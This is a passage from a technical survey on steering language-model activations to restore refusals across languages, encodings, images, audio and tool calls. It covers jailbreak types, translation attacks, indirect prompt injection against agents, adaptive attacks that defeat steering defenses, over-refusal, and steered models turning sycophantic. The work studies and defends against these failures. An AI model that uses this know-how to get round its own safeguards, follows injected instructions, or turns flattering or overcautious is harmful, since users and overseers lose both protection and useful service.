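These figures probably overstate how well the classifier works. Several of the text tests contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On five such sets, translated into all 73 languages, OMNIGuard detected 87% to 90% of the prompts. On two sets that also included harmless text, its accuracy was only 75% to 77%, slightly below that of the PolyGuard classifier. The image tests also contain only harmful requests, and about 85% of the image training examples were harmful.

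The jump on code may also not reflect better detection of harm. The harmful prompts were instructions and the harmless ones were online comments, so the classifier may have learned from a few examples to tell instructions from comments.

OMNIGuard's failure on encoded text in images fits the decoding hypothesis well. Among harmful requests written in images, it caught all those with rotated or mirrored letters but only 0.4% of those with encoded text.

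### How much of the signal survives controls

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that a classifier can easily seem to detect harmful content in encoded text. They studied Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two models that label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states for plain text, then applied it to 19 encodings.

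After all controls, harm still appeared readable in three encodings for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. An ordinary significance test had suggested 17 and 12, but harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding preserves much of that difference. Controlling for length reduced the counts to six and seven. The remaining reduction came from further controls, including one that tested the classifier only on prompts it had not seen in plain text.

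The study discarded one result that had looked like its main discovery. Llama Guard seemed to represent the harm in 77% of harmful prompts written in one cipher, but it blocked none of them. The model Llama Guard was built from could not decode that cipher at all, so the classifier was almost certainly responding to something other than the harm.

The clearest surviving case was text with invisible characters inserted. Llama Guard let through about 8 of 100 harmful prompts in which the harm was readable, and WildGuard about 7. A borrowed signal could in principle help with these. For true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues call the result "unmeasured", because their classifier might miss harm that the model represents in a different form or position.

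OMNIGuard had no comparable control for length, and it trained on some of the encodings. Its accuracy was sometimes fairly high even on encodings where the underlying model could barely judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The 73% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the harm.

Even with perfect detection, a system could block a flagged prompt, but adding the harm direction may not make the model refuse it, as the gate's results in rare languages showed. A study of encoded prompts would also need harmless encoded controls, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) finds are usually missing. It describes one exception, in which gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated up to 40% of safe requests containing alarming vocabulary as unsafe once they were encoded.

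### Vectors from other kinds of jailbreak

Researchers have restored refusals across different kinds of adversarial prompt, though not across ciphers. Ball and Panickssery (2024), in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, reported the first results, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extended them. They collected 26 kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play, distracting extra tasks and strings of apparent gibberish. For each effective kind, they computed a vector at the last token of the instruction:

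v = average h (request with jailbreak) − average h (same request alone)

They then subtracted v at every token position in one middle layer while the model processed jailbreaks of the same and other kinds, all of which had succeeded before. The table gives the share that still succeeded, averaged over the vectors. For the middle column, the researchers first removed the part of v that lies along the harm direction.

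| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without the harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A vector from one kind of jailbreak thus stops most of the others. The harm component accounts for much of this effect on every model except MPT, which suggests that many jailbreaks lower the harmfulness score in a similar way. Random vectors also stopped 20% to 43% of the attacks, so some jailbreaks fail under almost any disturbance.

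The steering tests used only harmful prompts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by as much as 16 points on Qwen. Ball and colleagues also left out two standard text encodings and all multi-turn attacks. If a model can't decode a cipher at the end of the prompt, a vector computed there might mainly represent the unusual format, and subtracting it might not restore refusal.

### From chat to tool calls

An *agent* is a model that can act by calling tools, such as programs that send email or edit files. Here the model can read the request, but safety training mostly taught it to refuse in conversation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. The last column shows how well a harm direction derived from chat separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present.

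| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, told to answer in text | Refused when told to use a tool | AUC of the chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 0.76 |

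The refusal rates are not strictly comparable, because a safety classifier judged the chat answers while a program checked for harmful calls in the tool conditions. Still, the drops are large, and much of each appears as soon as the tools are visible.

The models evidently still represent the harm, but at the same harmfulness score, a model with tools is less likely to refuse a request than one without. In the worked example, this would be like raising the score at which the model refuses from 3 to 5.

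Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tried to repair such failures. They wrote matching chat and tool-use versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The tools could, for example, send a wire transfer or change a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

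Their first repair worked like ShiftDC but used the chat version of a request instead of a caption. At one layer, it set each tool prompt's refusal score to that of its chat version.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by a safe call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 93% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 80% |
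| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 96% |

Most unsafe calls remained on every model except Gemma. The findings of Rodríguez and colleagues suggest one reason. If a model with tools refuses only at a score of 5, for example, restoring its chat score of 4 is not enough. On Llama-3.1-70B, tools had hardly lowered the score, so there was little to restore.

Adding more of the direction prevented more unsafe calls but also many harmless ones. On Qwen, the largest addition that left its output coherent cut the rate of unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but it also cut the rate of tool calls on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. A small addition worked better on Mistral, where it cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without changing harmless tool use. On some models, a written safety reminder reduced unsafe calls more than adding the direction did. On Gemma, 3% of the requests it refused in chat led to unsafe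 calls when it was given a reminder, compared with 25% when it was given a neutral instruction.

These results may understate what a borrowed direction can do. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart. That layer was more than 80% of the way through each model, and Ball and colleagues found late layers much less effective for steering. Ablating the chosen direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, although ablating a refusal direction should make a model refuse fewer. Only Command-R's direction passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to exclude directions with large side effects.

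A better direction might still need a different strength for each domain. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a direction controlling whether a model calls a tool works on new tasks and interfaces, although in the cross-domain tests its strength was reset using examples from the new domain.

### Harm spread over many steps

The tool experiments tested single calls, and no comparable test seems to exist for writing code or for long tasks. In a long task, an agent might look up an address, copy a file and send a message, each of which is harmless by itself. George Ingebretsen, commenting on Ball and Panickssery's post, suggested that if an attacker spreads the harm over enough turns, the harmfulness score may never reach the refusal threshold.

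Combining scores over time could help if each step carries a weak signal. Suppose step scores average 1 in a harmful task and 0 in a harmless one, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. One step then gives an AUC of 0.76, while the average of ten steps gives 0.99. Averaging doesn't help if each step of the harmful task looks exactly like a harmless one.

Real scores are also unlikely to be independent. He et al. use a classifier that flags a conversation only if several parts of it look harmful, but they report that it can still flag long, legitimate technical discussions.

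## What the interventions cost in capability and in safety elsewhere

A repair can stop harmful answers and still leave a model less useful, or less safe in some other way. Most studies check whether the model refuses more harmless requests or scores lower on multiple-choice tests, but these checks miss several kinds of damage. In the broadest study of side effects, steering hardly changed reasoning scores but often made models more likely to flatter users or shifted their moral and political judgments.

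### Four kinds of cost

Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect. Faruna's clamp made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request in four African languages. Interventions can also reduce accuracy. With MARS, Qwen3.5 gave a quarter fewer correct answers on an exam with images.

Steering can also change what a model writes, or the language it writes in, without causing a refusal or a wrong answer on a test. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar swapped Vietnamese features for Chinese ones in Qwen, much of the output was no longer in Vietnamese. The repair can also make a model less safe on some inputs. Without Khmer examples, the gate built by Aziz and colleagues made Llama refuse fewer harmful Khmer prompts than before.

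### What the usual measures miss

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU measure only which option the model picks, so a steered model could pick the right letter and still write rambling answers in Swahili or switch to English halfway through.

These tests also can't show much loss if the model already scored poorly. Aziz and colleagues report that their gate preserved accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the test that covers four of their six low-resource languages. The models scored between 23% and 35% on it, and guessing would give 25%. Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili before steering, about what a model would get if it knew 5% of the answers and guessed the rest. Forgetting everything would therefore lower its score by only about four points. Gemma refuses 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and only 1% of harmless ones, so it evidently understands a good deal of Swahili. Its near-chance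 score may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test.

The test questions are also harmless, so the gate should have ablated the harmfulness direction for most of them. The results therefore show little about how much adding the direction reduces capability. The refusal tests don't show this either, because they stopped every answer after 128 tokens.

KL divergence, which Faruna used to check the clamp, is calculated from the next-token probabilities before steering (p) and after it (q):

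KL = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Wang and colleagues discarded refusal vectors that pushed this above 0.2 at the first token of the answer. Suppose that steering raises the probability of a refusal opening from 1% to 20% on every harmless prompt, and that all other openings keep their relative chances. The divergence is then:

0.99 × log (0.99 / 0.80) + 0.01 × log (0.01 / 0.20) ≈ 0.18

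This vector would pass, even though a model that samples its words would begin one in five answers to harmless requests with a refusal. Wang and colleagues also selected vectors by ablating them, so the limit probably doesn't measure the effect of adding them.

Another measure is *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Kompella and Mahajan measured it on English Wikipedia articles while changing different parts of Sarvam-30B. Halving the output of a late component that suppresses refusal made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and raised perplexity by only 9%. Tripling the output of a component that promotes refusal raised perplexity 24-fold and produced no refusals. They did not measure perplexity when they added the harm direction, their closest intervention to a borrowed vector. Perplexity on English articles would also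 be a poor measure of the quality of answers in Hindi or Tamil.

Refusal rates on harmless prompts depend on which prompts a study uses. Many studies use Alpaca's everyday instructions, which few models would refuse. As Zhang and colleagues found with blank images, a change can greatly increase refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous while barely affecting refusals of ordinary ones. Test sets such as XSTest, which includes questions like how to kill a Python process, reveal this better. But even a good refusal test counts a wrong answer, or one in the wrong language, as a success.

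### Changed answers to factual questions

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) examined the content of answers more directly. Some questions, such as what nationality a person with dual citizenship has, have several correct answers, and a model may give different ones in different languages. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. This is the reverse of borrowing from English, but the method is similar.

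The steering vector was the average hidden state for answers the model preferred in the target language minus the average for those it preferred in English. Manev compared steering with a persona prompt, an instruction to think like a typical person from the relevant country, and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), further training that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. All three methods usually moved the answers in the intended direction on questions the model answered differently in the two languages.

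Manev then measured side effects on factual questions that needed no correction. Another test used 50 questions per language about customs, such as when people in Spain eat dinner. For each, the model chose between an answer typical of the target country and one typical of English-speaking countries.

| Method | Average change on ordinary questions | Target-country custom chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 32.7% |
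| Persona prompt | 0.0034 | 86.0% |
| Steering | 0.0181 | 33.3% |
| DPO on the same answer pairs | 0.0019 | 32.7% |

The middle column gives the change in *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 when the model's English and target-language answers match and grows as they diverge. Steering disturbed ordinary answers about five times as much as the persona prompt and ten times as much as DPO. Nearly all of the change was an increase in distance. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the match worse for 182 subjects and better for 36. Manev measured agreement between languages, not correctness, so a worse match doesn't necessarily mean a false answer.

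The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering. Manev chose each vector's layer and strength for its effect on the disputed questions, with no limit on side effects. The persona prompt also specifies the same perspective that the questions about customs test. Still, steering's gains clearly didn't extend beyond the kind of question used to build the vector. A refusal vector tested on one set of translated prompts could be just as narrow.

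### Effects on other kinds of safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across 18 datasets in nine areas. They used five steering methods to make Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured how much scores changed in the areas they had not targeted:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

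Rises and falls in a score count equally toward entanglement, and large changes get extra weight. If one score fell by 30 points and nine others stayed the same, entanglement would be about 9.5 points.

The largest changes were in social behaviors such as flattering the user, favoring certain products and prolonging conversations needlessly, which got worse by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal worsened commonsense moral judgments by up to 26%, though the effect was negligible on Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved political views 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. A study that uses only MMLU or a similar test therefore measures only the abilities that steering is least likely to damage.

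Siu and colleagues tested only the removal of refusals. They said they did not test adding them because a refusal vector makes models refuse everything and because their models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. Neither reason holds for rare languages, where models answer many harmful prompts and a gate can add the vector selectively. The side effects of adding refusals in these languages remain largely unknown.

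Their results on removal are relevant to the gate, because it ablates the harmfulness direction whenever it classifies a prompt as harmless. Most ordinary users would therefore get a mild form of the intervention that made models more flattering. The effect may be much smaller, because the gate ablates at one layer, while one of the strongest methods for suppressing refusal in *SteeringSafety* ablates at every layer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

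Siu and colleagues also compared two ways to limit side effects. Their standard setup rejected any vector with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on Alpaca prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a gate like the one in CAST suppressed refusal about as strongly as using no filter, while entanglement stayed near the filtered level. The gate worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set it, so it allowed steering too often.

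### How an unrelated vector can weaken refusal

A steering vector can affect refusal even if its purpose is unrelated to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed each vector from pairs of answers to the same multiple-choice questions, one with the trait and one without.

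The researchers added the vectors while the models processed 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak forbids apologies and warnings, and the other makes the model start its answer with a given sentence. Some vectors raised attack success by as much as 57 points, and others lowered it by as much as 50. With plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

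The effects often had no obvious connection to the trait. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights generally lowered attack success, but it made the Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness had the opposite effects.

These effects make more sense geometrically. Adding m times a vector v changes the score along the refusal direction u by

m(v · u) = m × length of v × cos(v, u)

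Suppose v has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with u. Adding it with m = 1.5 lowers the score by 3. In the earlier worked example, the average harmful English prompt would drop from 4 to 1, well below the refusal point of 3. A long vector can therefore seriously weaken refusal even if it is fairly close to perpendicular to the refusal direction.

The measurements broadly fit this account. With the jailbreak that dictates the opening sentence, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to u and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 on the five larger models, but the smallest model showed no clear relationship.

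The overlap with u predicts a vector's effect well but directly causes only a small part of it. When Li and colleagues removed the component along u from each vector, the average effect on the larger models shrank by 15% to 25%. They suggest that other directions also control refusal, or that later layers recreate the missing component.

Vectors and maps that carry accuracy over from English could cause the same problem. INCLINE, CIF and the vectors of Mahmoud and colleagues are meant to improve answers, but if they overlap even slightly with the refusal direction, they could make a model refuse more or less often, and testing accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

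### Removing the component that weakens refusal

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, propose a remedy. Instead of removing the known refusal direction from a steering vector, they search for the direction whose removal best restores safety. They call the method CAST, although it is unrelated to Conditional Activation Steering. The search must respect two limits. The new vector has to change the model's answers in nearly the same way as the old one, and it must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely than they are without steering. To enforce this, the method minimizes

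safety loss + λ₁(effect loss − allowed loss) + λ₂(false-refusal loss)

The safety loss grows when steering makes refusals of harmful prompts less likely. After each step, λ₁ and λ₂ each rise if the vector breaks the corresponding limit and fall otherwise, so the search gives more weight to any requirement the vector fails.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success averaged across these vectors and seven conditions, including three kinds of attack that the search did not use.

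| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. The refusal rate on XSTest prompts was at most about 3 points higher than the unsteered model's.

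Both limits were necessary. The original corrigibility vector raised attack success on Llama by 18.4 points, and the full method reduced that increase to 1.6 points. Without either limit, attack success fell slightly below its starting level, but false refusals rose by 50 points. Many studies of borrowed signals report only the equivalent of attack success.

The researchers conclude that the safety cost can be separated from the intended effect, though this holds better when they remove one direction than when they remove several. When they removed two directions from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell a little further, but the vector lost more than half of its effect on the trait.

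Nobody appears to have tried this remedy on a borrowed signal. It should suit vectors meant to improve accuracy, and its two limits would also help with refusal vectors. For example, researchers could search for the vector that best restores refusals in Swahili without changing answers to harmless Swahili requests.

### Random and shuffled directions as controls

Ball and colleagues found that even random vectors stop some jailbreaks, so researchers need to show that their chosen direction matters. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used two controls for this in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They gave three vision-language models 900 questions whose accompanying images lacked the information needed to answer them. To get their vector, they took a model's average hidden state for the questions it had declined to answer and subtracted the average for those it had answered.

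The first control was a random vector of the same length. If it had worked equally well, any vector of that length would have been enough. But a random vector is a weak control because it is nearly at right angles to most directions the model uses.

For the second, stricter control, the researchers shuffled the "declined" and "answered" labels within each category of question and recomputed the vector. The new vector still came from real hidden states and the same mix of questions, but it no longer reflected which questions the model had declined.

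The real vector raised the refusal rate by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either control did. This is fairly good evidence that the direction matters, although the study used only one random and one shuffled vector per model and tested them with two of the seven prompt versions.

The vector also had few visible side effects. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, and accuracy on the MMMU exam changed by less than half a point. However, on 2.0% to 4.9% of the questions, the vector switched the models from declining to answering. An overall rise in refusals can hide such losses. In one comparison between prompts, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate changed by only 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its replies changed type.

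Counting refusals can also overstate how well a method works. After some kinds of further training, up to a third of a model's replies both declined the question and tried to answer it. Under MARS, some of InternVL's replies contained refusal phrases but were still unsafe, and these may have been mixed in the same way.

Few of the studies of borrowed signals include such controls. Kompella and Mahajan used a random vector, and Ahmad and colleagues shuffled their translation pairs. For an English refusal vector, the equivalent would be to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels on the English prompts, compute a new vector from them, and add it to Yoruba prompts at the same strength. If the original vector worked better than the shuffled one, that would show that its direction matters, but it could still cause over-refusal.

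### Safety gains and costs compared

The table compares the safety gains and drawbacks of the main methods. None of the figures cover flattery or moral judgment, where *SteeringSafety* found some of the largest changes.

| Method and test | Safety gain | Measured cost | Not measured, or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English vector, Wang and colleagues (Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba) | Harmful requests answered: 58% → 28% | None measured | Harmless refusals and accuracy |
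| Gate with target-language examples, Aziz and colleagues (three models, six languages) | Harmful requests refused: 43.9% → 67.2% | Harmless requests refused: 9.9% → 12.7%; answers take 0.7% to 2.2% longer | Long answers; accuracy in Burmese and Khmer |
| Clamp (Qwen2.5-7B, Hausa) | Harmful requests refused: 4% → 55% | Harmless requests refused: 50% | Accuracy at this strength |
| Harm direction at every step, Kompella and Mahajan (Sarvam-30B) | Refuses 65% of harmful prompts it had answered | Refuses 4% of harmless prompts | Perplexity |
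| INCLINE (BLOOMZ-7B1) | Not measured | Answers take 12% longer | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests |
| CMRM for each prompt (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Unsafe answers: 61.5% → 3.2% | ScienceQA accuracy: 68.0% → 66.1% | Accuracy loss disputed: 19 points in a later study |
| ShiftDC (LLaVA-1.5-7B, clearly harmful categories) | Attack success: 53.3% → 10.3% | At most 1.6 points more false alarms | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
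| MARS (Qwen3.5 9B, images) | Harmful images refused: 22.9% → 51.1% | MMMU accuracy: 50.8% → 38.2% | Refusals of harmless videos |
| SARSteer (Qwen2-Audio) | Attack success: 51.6% → 10.8% | Little change in general audio ability | Harmless refusals uncertain, because the phrase list can count ordinary answers |
| Refusal direction for tool use (Qwen3-14B) | Unsafe tool calls: 54% → 24% | Tool calls on harmless requests: 66% → 48% | Long tasks |

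## Whether the repairs hold against attackers who adapt

Almost all the safety gains described so far were measured on prompts that researchers chose without the repair in mind. An *adaptive attacker* knows about a defense and designs inputs to get around it. Few studies of steering defenses include such an attacker, and the results vary widely between models. In one test on Qwen2-VL, ordinary attacks on a steering defense succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks designed with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 62%. The repairs may still help when users aren't trying to defeat them.

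### Four kinds of user

The easiest case is an ordinary user who types a request in Yoruba or Swahili and makes no effort to disguise it, even when it is harmful. Average refusal rates are the right measure here, and this is the user the English vector, the gate and the clamp could protect. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* limits its safety claims to direct harmful requests and leaves adversarial prompts out of scope.

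Some attackers copy attacks that already work. ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and MARS could protect against these attacks, since HADES and similar benchmarks are collections of known attacks. For the language repairs, the best-known attack is translation, and the attacker can choose the language. The gate built by Aziz and colleagues raised refusals of harmful prompts to an average of 67.2% across six languages. In each model's weakest language, the rate was 32.2% on Qwen (Amharic), 32.3% on Llama (Amharic) and 85.1% on Gemma (Burmese).

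A more determined attacker tests a hosted model repeatedly and sees only its answers. Small failure rates then add up. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fifty has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail however they are worded, but a low average success rate still offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. A repair helps against this attacker only if it also works on unusual inputs.

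None of these methods can protect against attackers who hold the weights, because the repair is extra code that they can leave out. They can also reverse a refusal vector to suppress refusals, a risk that Faruna acknowledges. If their target is a hosted model, they can practice on their own copy first. They could probably reconstruct the vector, because researchers developed most of the repairs on open models with public prompts.

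### Why a repair for average inputs can fail on chosen ones

An added vector has a limited size. In the worked example, the model refuses at a harmfulness score of 3, and harmful prompts in the well-separated language average 2. Adding 1.5 raises the average to 3.5. If an attacker can reword a typical request so that its score falls by more than 0.5, the model answers again. In general, for a prompt with score s and an addition λ, the attack works if it lowers the score by more than

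margin = s + λ − 3

A larger λ widens the margin but also pushes harmless prompts toward refusal. Harmless prompts in this language average −1, so the typical one reaches the refusal point when λ is 4. The margin for a typical harmful prompt is then 3, the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. A fixed addition can't widen the margin further without making the model refuse the typical harmless prompt.

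A gate avoids this limit by adding the vector only to prompts that look harmful, but a tiny change to a prompt near the gate's threshold can reverse the outcome. Suppose the gate uses only the harmfulness score, with a threshold of 0.5, and adds 5.3 to prompts above it. A harmful prompt that scores 0.6 moves to 5.9, and the model refuses. One that scores 0.4 drops to 0 because the method ablates the direction for prompts below the threshold, and the model does not refuse.

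Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster at this boundary. On all three models, Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts the models still answered lay closer to the boundary than those the method had corrected. The same was true of harmless prompts that the models newly refused. These were ordinary translated prompts, whereas an attacker would deliberately search for such cases. Aziz and colleagues say their method does not guarantee robustness to adversarial prompts.

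Ablation could make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks that get past the gate. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering methods designed to reduce over-refusal. The steered models still refused most ordinary harmful requests, but their robustness to jailbreaks fell by 35% to 55% on Llama-8B-Instruct. Testing only plain harmful prompts would have missed most of this drop.

The clamp guarantees a minimum score whatever the prompt says, so it has no such boundary. But an attacker can change parts of the hidden state that the clamp doesn't control, and the work on unrelated steering vectors showed that such changes can weaken refusal too.

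ShiftDC depends on a caption, which may omit the dangerous part of a picture. ECSO has a related weakness because the model checks its own reply without the image. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that ECSO raised Molmo2's refusal rate on HADES from 17.2% to 73.2%, but left Gemma 3 at 17.9% and hardly changed InternVL's rate of 16.7%. The researchers attribute the weak results to the missing image, though this doesn't explain the large gain on Molmo2.

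### Stronger forms of steering

One reply to these objections is to make the correction depend on the input. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, did this for vision-language models. (They are not the groups behind PolyRefuse, INCLINE or VoxSafeBench.) Their method, ASTRA, subtracts a jailbreak direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − α · max(0, cos(h − n, v)) · (length of h) · v

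Here n is the average hidden state over many image-and-text prompts. An input that points more strongly along v receives a larger correction, and one that points the other way receives none. The correction still cannot exceed α times the length of h.

Subtracting n was essential. Ordinary attacks on Qwen2-VL succeeded an average of 49.8% of the time without this step and 11.2% with it. MARS centers hidden states for much the same reason.

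A defense can also use more than one direction. *SafeSteer* (2025) rebuilds its steering vector from the five main directions of variation in a set of hidden-state differences. On LLaVA-1.5, 13.4% of 320 known attacks succeeded with the raw vector, 10.9% with the rebuilt one, and 5.9% when the method also adjusted the steering strength to the input. Using more than five directions worsened the results, probably because the extra ones were mostly noise.

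This reply is less convincing for rare languages, since *Minionese* found that only the main refusal direction carried over from English. The results for MARS also showed that steering more layers isn't reliably safer.

Providers can also add an independent filter, so an attacker would have to defeat both the filter and the steering at once. But the filter needs to be tested separately against attackers who adapt, and it helps little if it misses the same unfamiliar inputs.

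### Defenses tested by their own authors

Wang and colleagues attacked ASTRA themselves by altering image pixels to provoke harmful answers. In the adaptive version, the attacker knew the model's weights, the steering vector, the average state n and the strength α. The table gives averages over four limits on how much the image could change. Toxicity scores for the model's text run from 0 to 100.

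| Test | No defense | ASTRA, ordinary attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MiniGPT-4-13B | 48.6% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| Attack success, Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 11.2% | 61.6% |
| Toxicity score, MiniGPT-4-13B | 48.8 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Toxicity score, Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.8 | 5.9 | 17.4 |

The researchers conclude that ASTRA still provides robust protection in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but on Qwen2-VL the adaptive attacker regained more than four fifths of the attack success the defense had removed. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, adaptive attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% without a defense. This attacker knew more than most real attackers would, though someone with an open model could learn much of the same information.

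Unlike most of the repairs in this literature, ASTRA also takes its vector from attacked images, not from text. The researchers tried two text-based vectors, but only against ordinary attacks. On Qwen2-VL, a refusal vector lowered average attack success from 71.5% to 33.9%, while a vector from written jailbreaks lowered it only to 69.1%. A vector that works on everyday images may therefore do little against images designed to cause failures. ASTRA's results against adaptive attacks don't show how MARS or ShiftDC would perform against them.

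Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer, which works on audio, against what they call adaptive attacks. They created two kinds of jailbreak as text, converted them to speech and played 50 examples of each to Kimi-Audio. SARSteer lowered attack success from 58% to 10% for one kind and from 14% to 6% for the other. The first result is encouraging, but the second is a change from seven successes to three, which could easily be chance. They do not describe optimizing either attack against the steered model, so these tests mainly show that SARSteer handles some jailbreaks it wasn't built from.

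They also distorted recordings of harmful questions for Qwen2-Audio. Without a defense, the distorted recordings succeeded 24% to 27% of the time, compared with 51.6% for clean ones, partly because the speech was harder to understand. SARSteer cut the success rate of the distorted recordings to 6% to 7%, but this is a poor test of robustness because the attack was already less effective than an ordinary recording.

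The main experiments on MARS use fixed benchmarks. *SafeSteer* includes an adaptive test, but its headline figure of 5.9% comes from known attacks. *STEERPROBE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three steering defenses, including CMRM, by changing the text of a harmful request, its image or both, while keeping the intent. The rate of harmful answers rose for all three, from 7.4% to 18.4% on average.

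### A more thorough test on a different problem

The most careful evaluation of a steering defense is in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which studied *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. CounterSteer compares a model's hidden states when it followed such instructions with those when it did not. It then subtracts the resulting direction from the hidden state of every token in the text that a tool returns.

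The method changes all such text, so attackers have no gate to trick into leaving the text unchanged. But the strength of the change is fixed, and some instructions can be too weakly marked for the method to stop.

Russinovich tested the defense with an automated attacker that rewrote its instructions in response to the defended agent's behavior. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 18% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 19% on Qwen3-30B. Both models kept about 94% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

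In another test on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker had the exact vector and strength, and 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. Keeping them secret therefore seems to add little protection. It would also be hard, because a vector rebuilt from the published recipe had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real one.

The defense was much weaker against attacks that tried to change a detail within a legitimate tool call, such as a recipient, than against attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool. After 24 wordings per case, attacks on details had succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, and attacks on the choice of tool in 3 of 18. The success rates for individual attempts were 30% and 0.7%, so even an attack that rarely works can succeed if the attacker keeps trying.

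Timing probably explains the difference. The model's decision to accept a changed detail could not be read from its hidden states before it began to answer, only as it wrote that part of the tool call. Encoded requests may pose a similar problem, since the model may decode them only while answering.

Fixed benchmarks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. On gpt-oss-20b, the PromptGuard-2 filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 48% to 21% but was almost useless against the adaptive attacker.

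### What an adequate test would include

The attacker should know the repair's vector, layers, strength and any threshold, and should design inputs against the repaired model. The attack also has to work well without the repair, because otherwise a low success rate doesn't show that the repair works. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) meets both requirements by training a separate attacker for each model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. The defense, which retrains the model to keep its hidden states stable, helped on most of the five models but not on Gemma-4-E4B.

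Tests of these repairs should also let the attacker choose the language, script and type of input. A study should report results for the combination with the weakest protection as well as the average, and show how the attacker's success rate changes with the number of attempts. If a repair for Yoruba leads attackers to switch to Amharic, the Yoruba results alone will overstate the protection.

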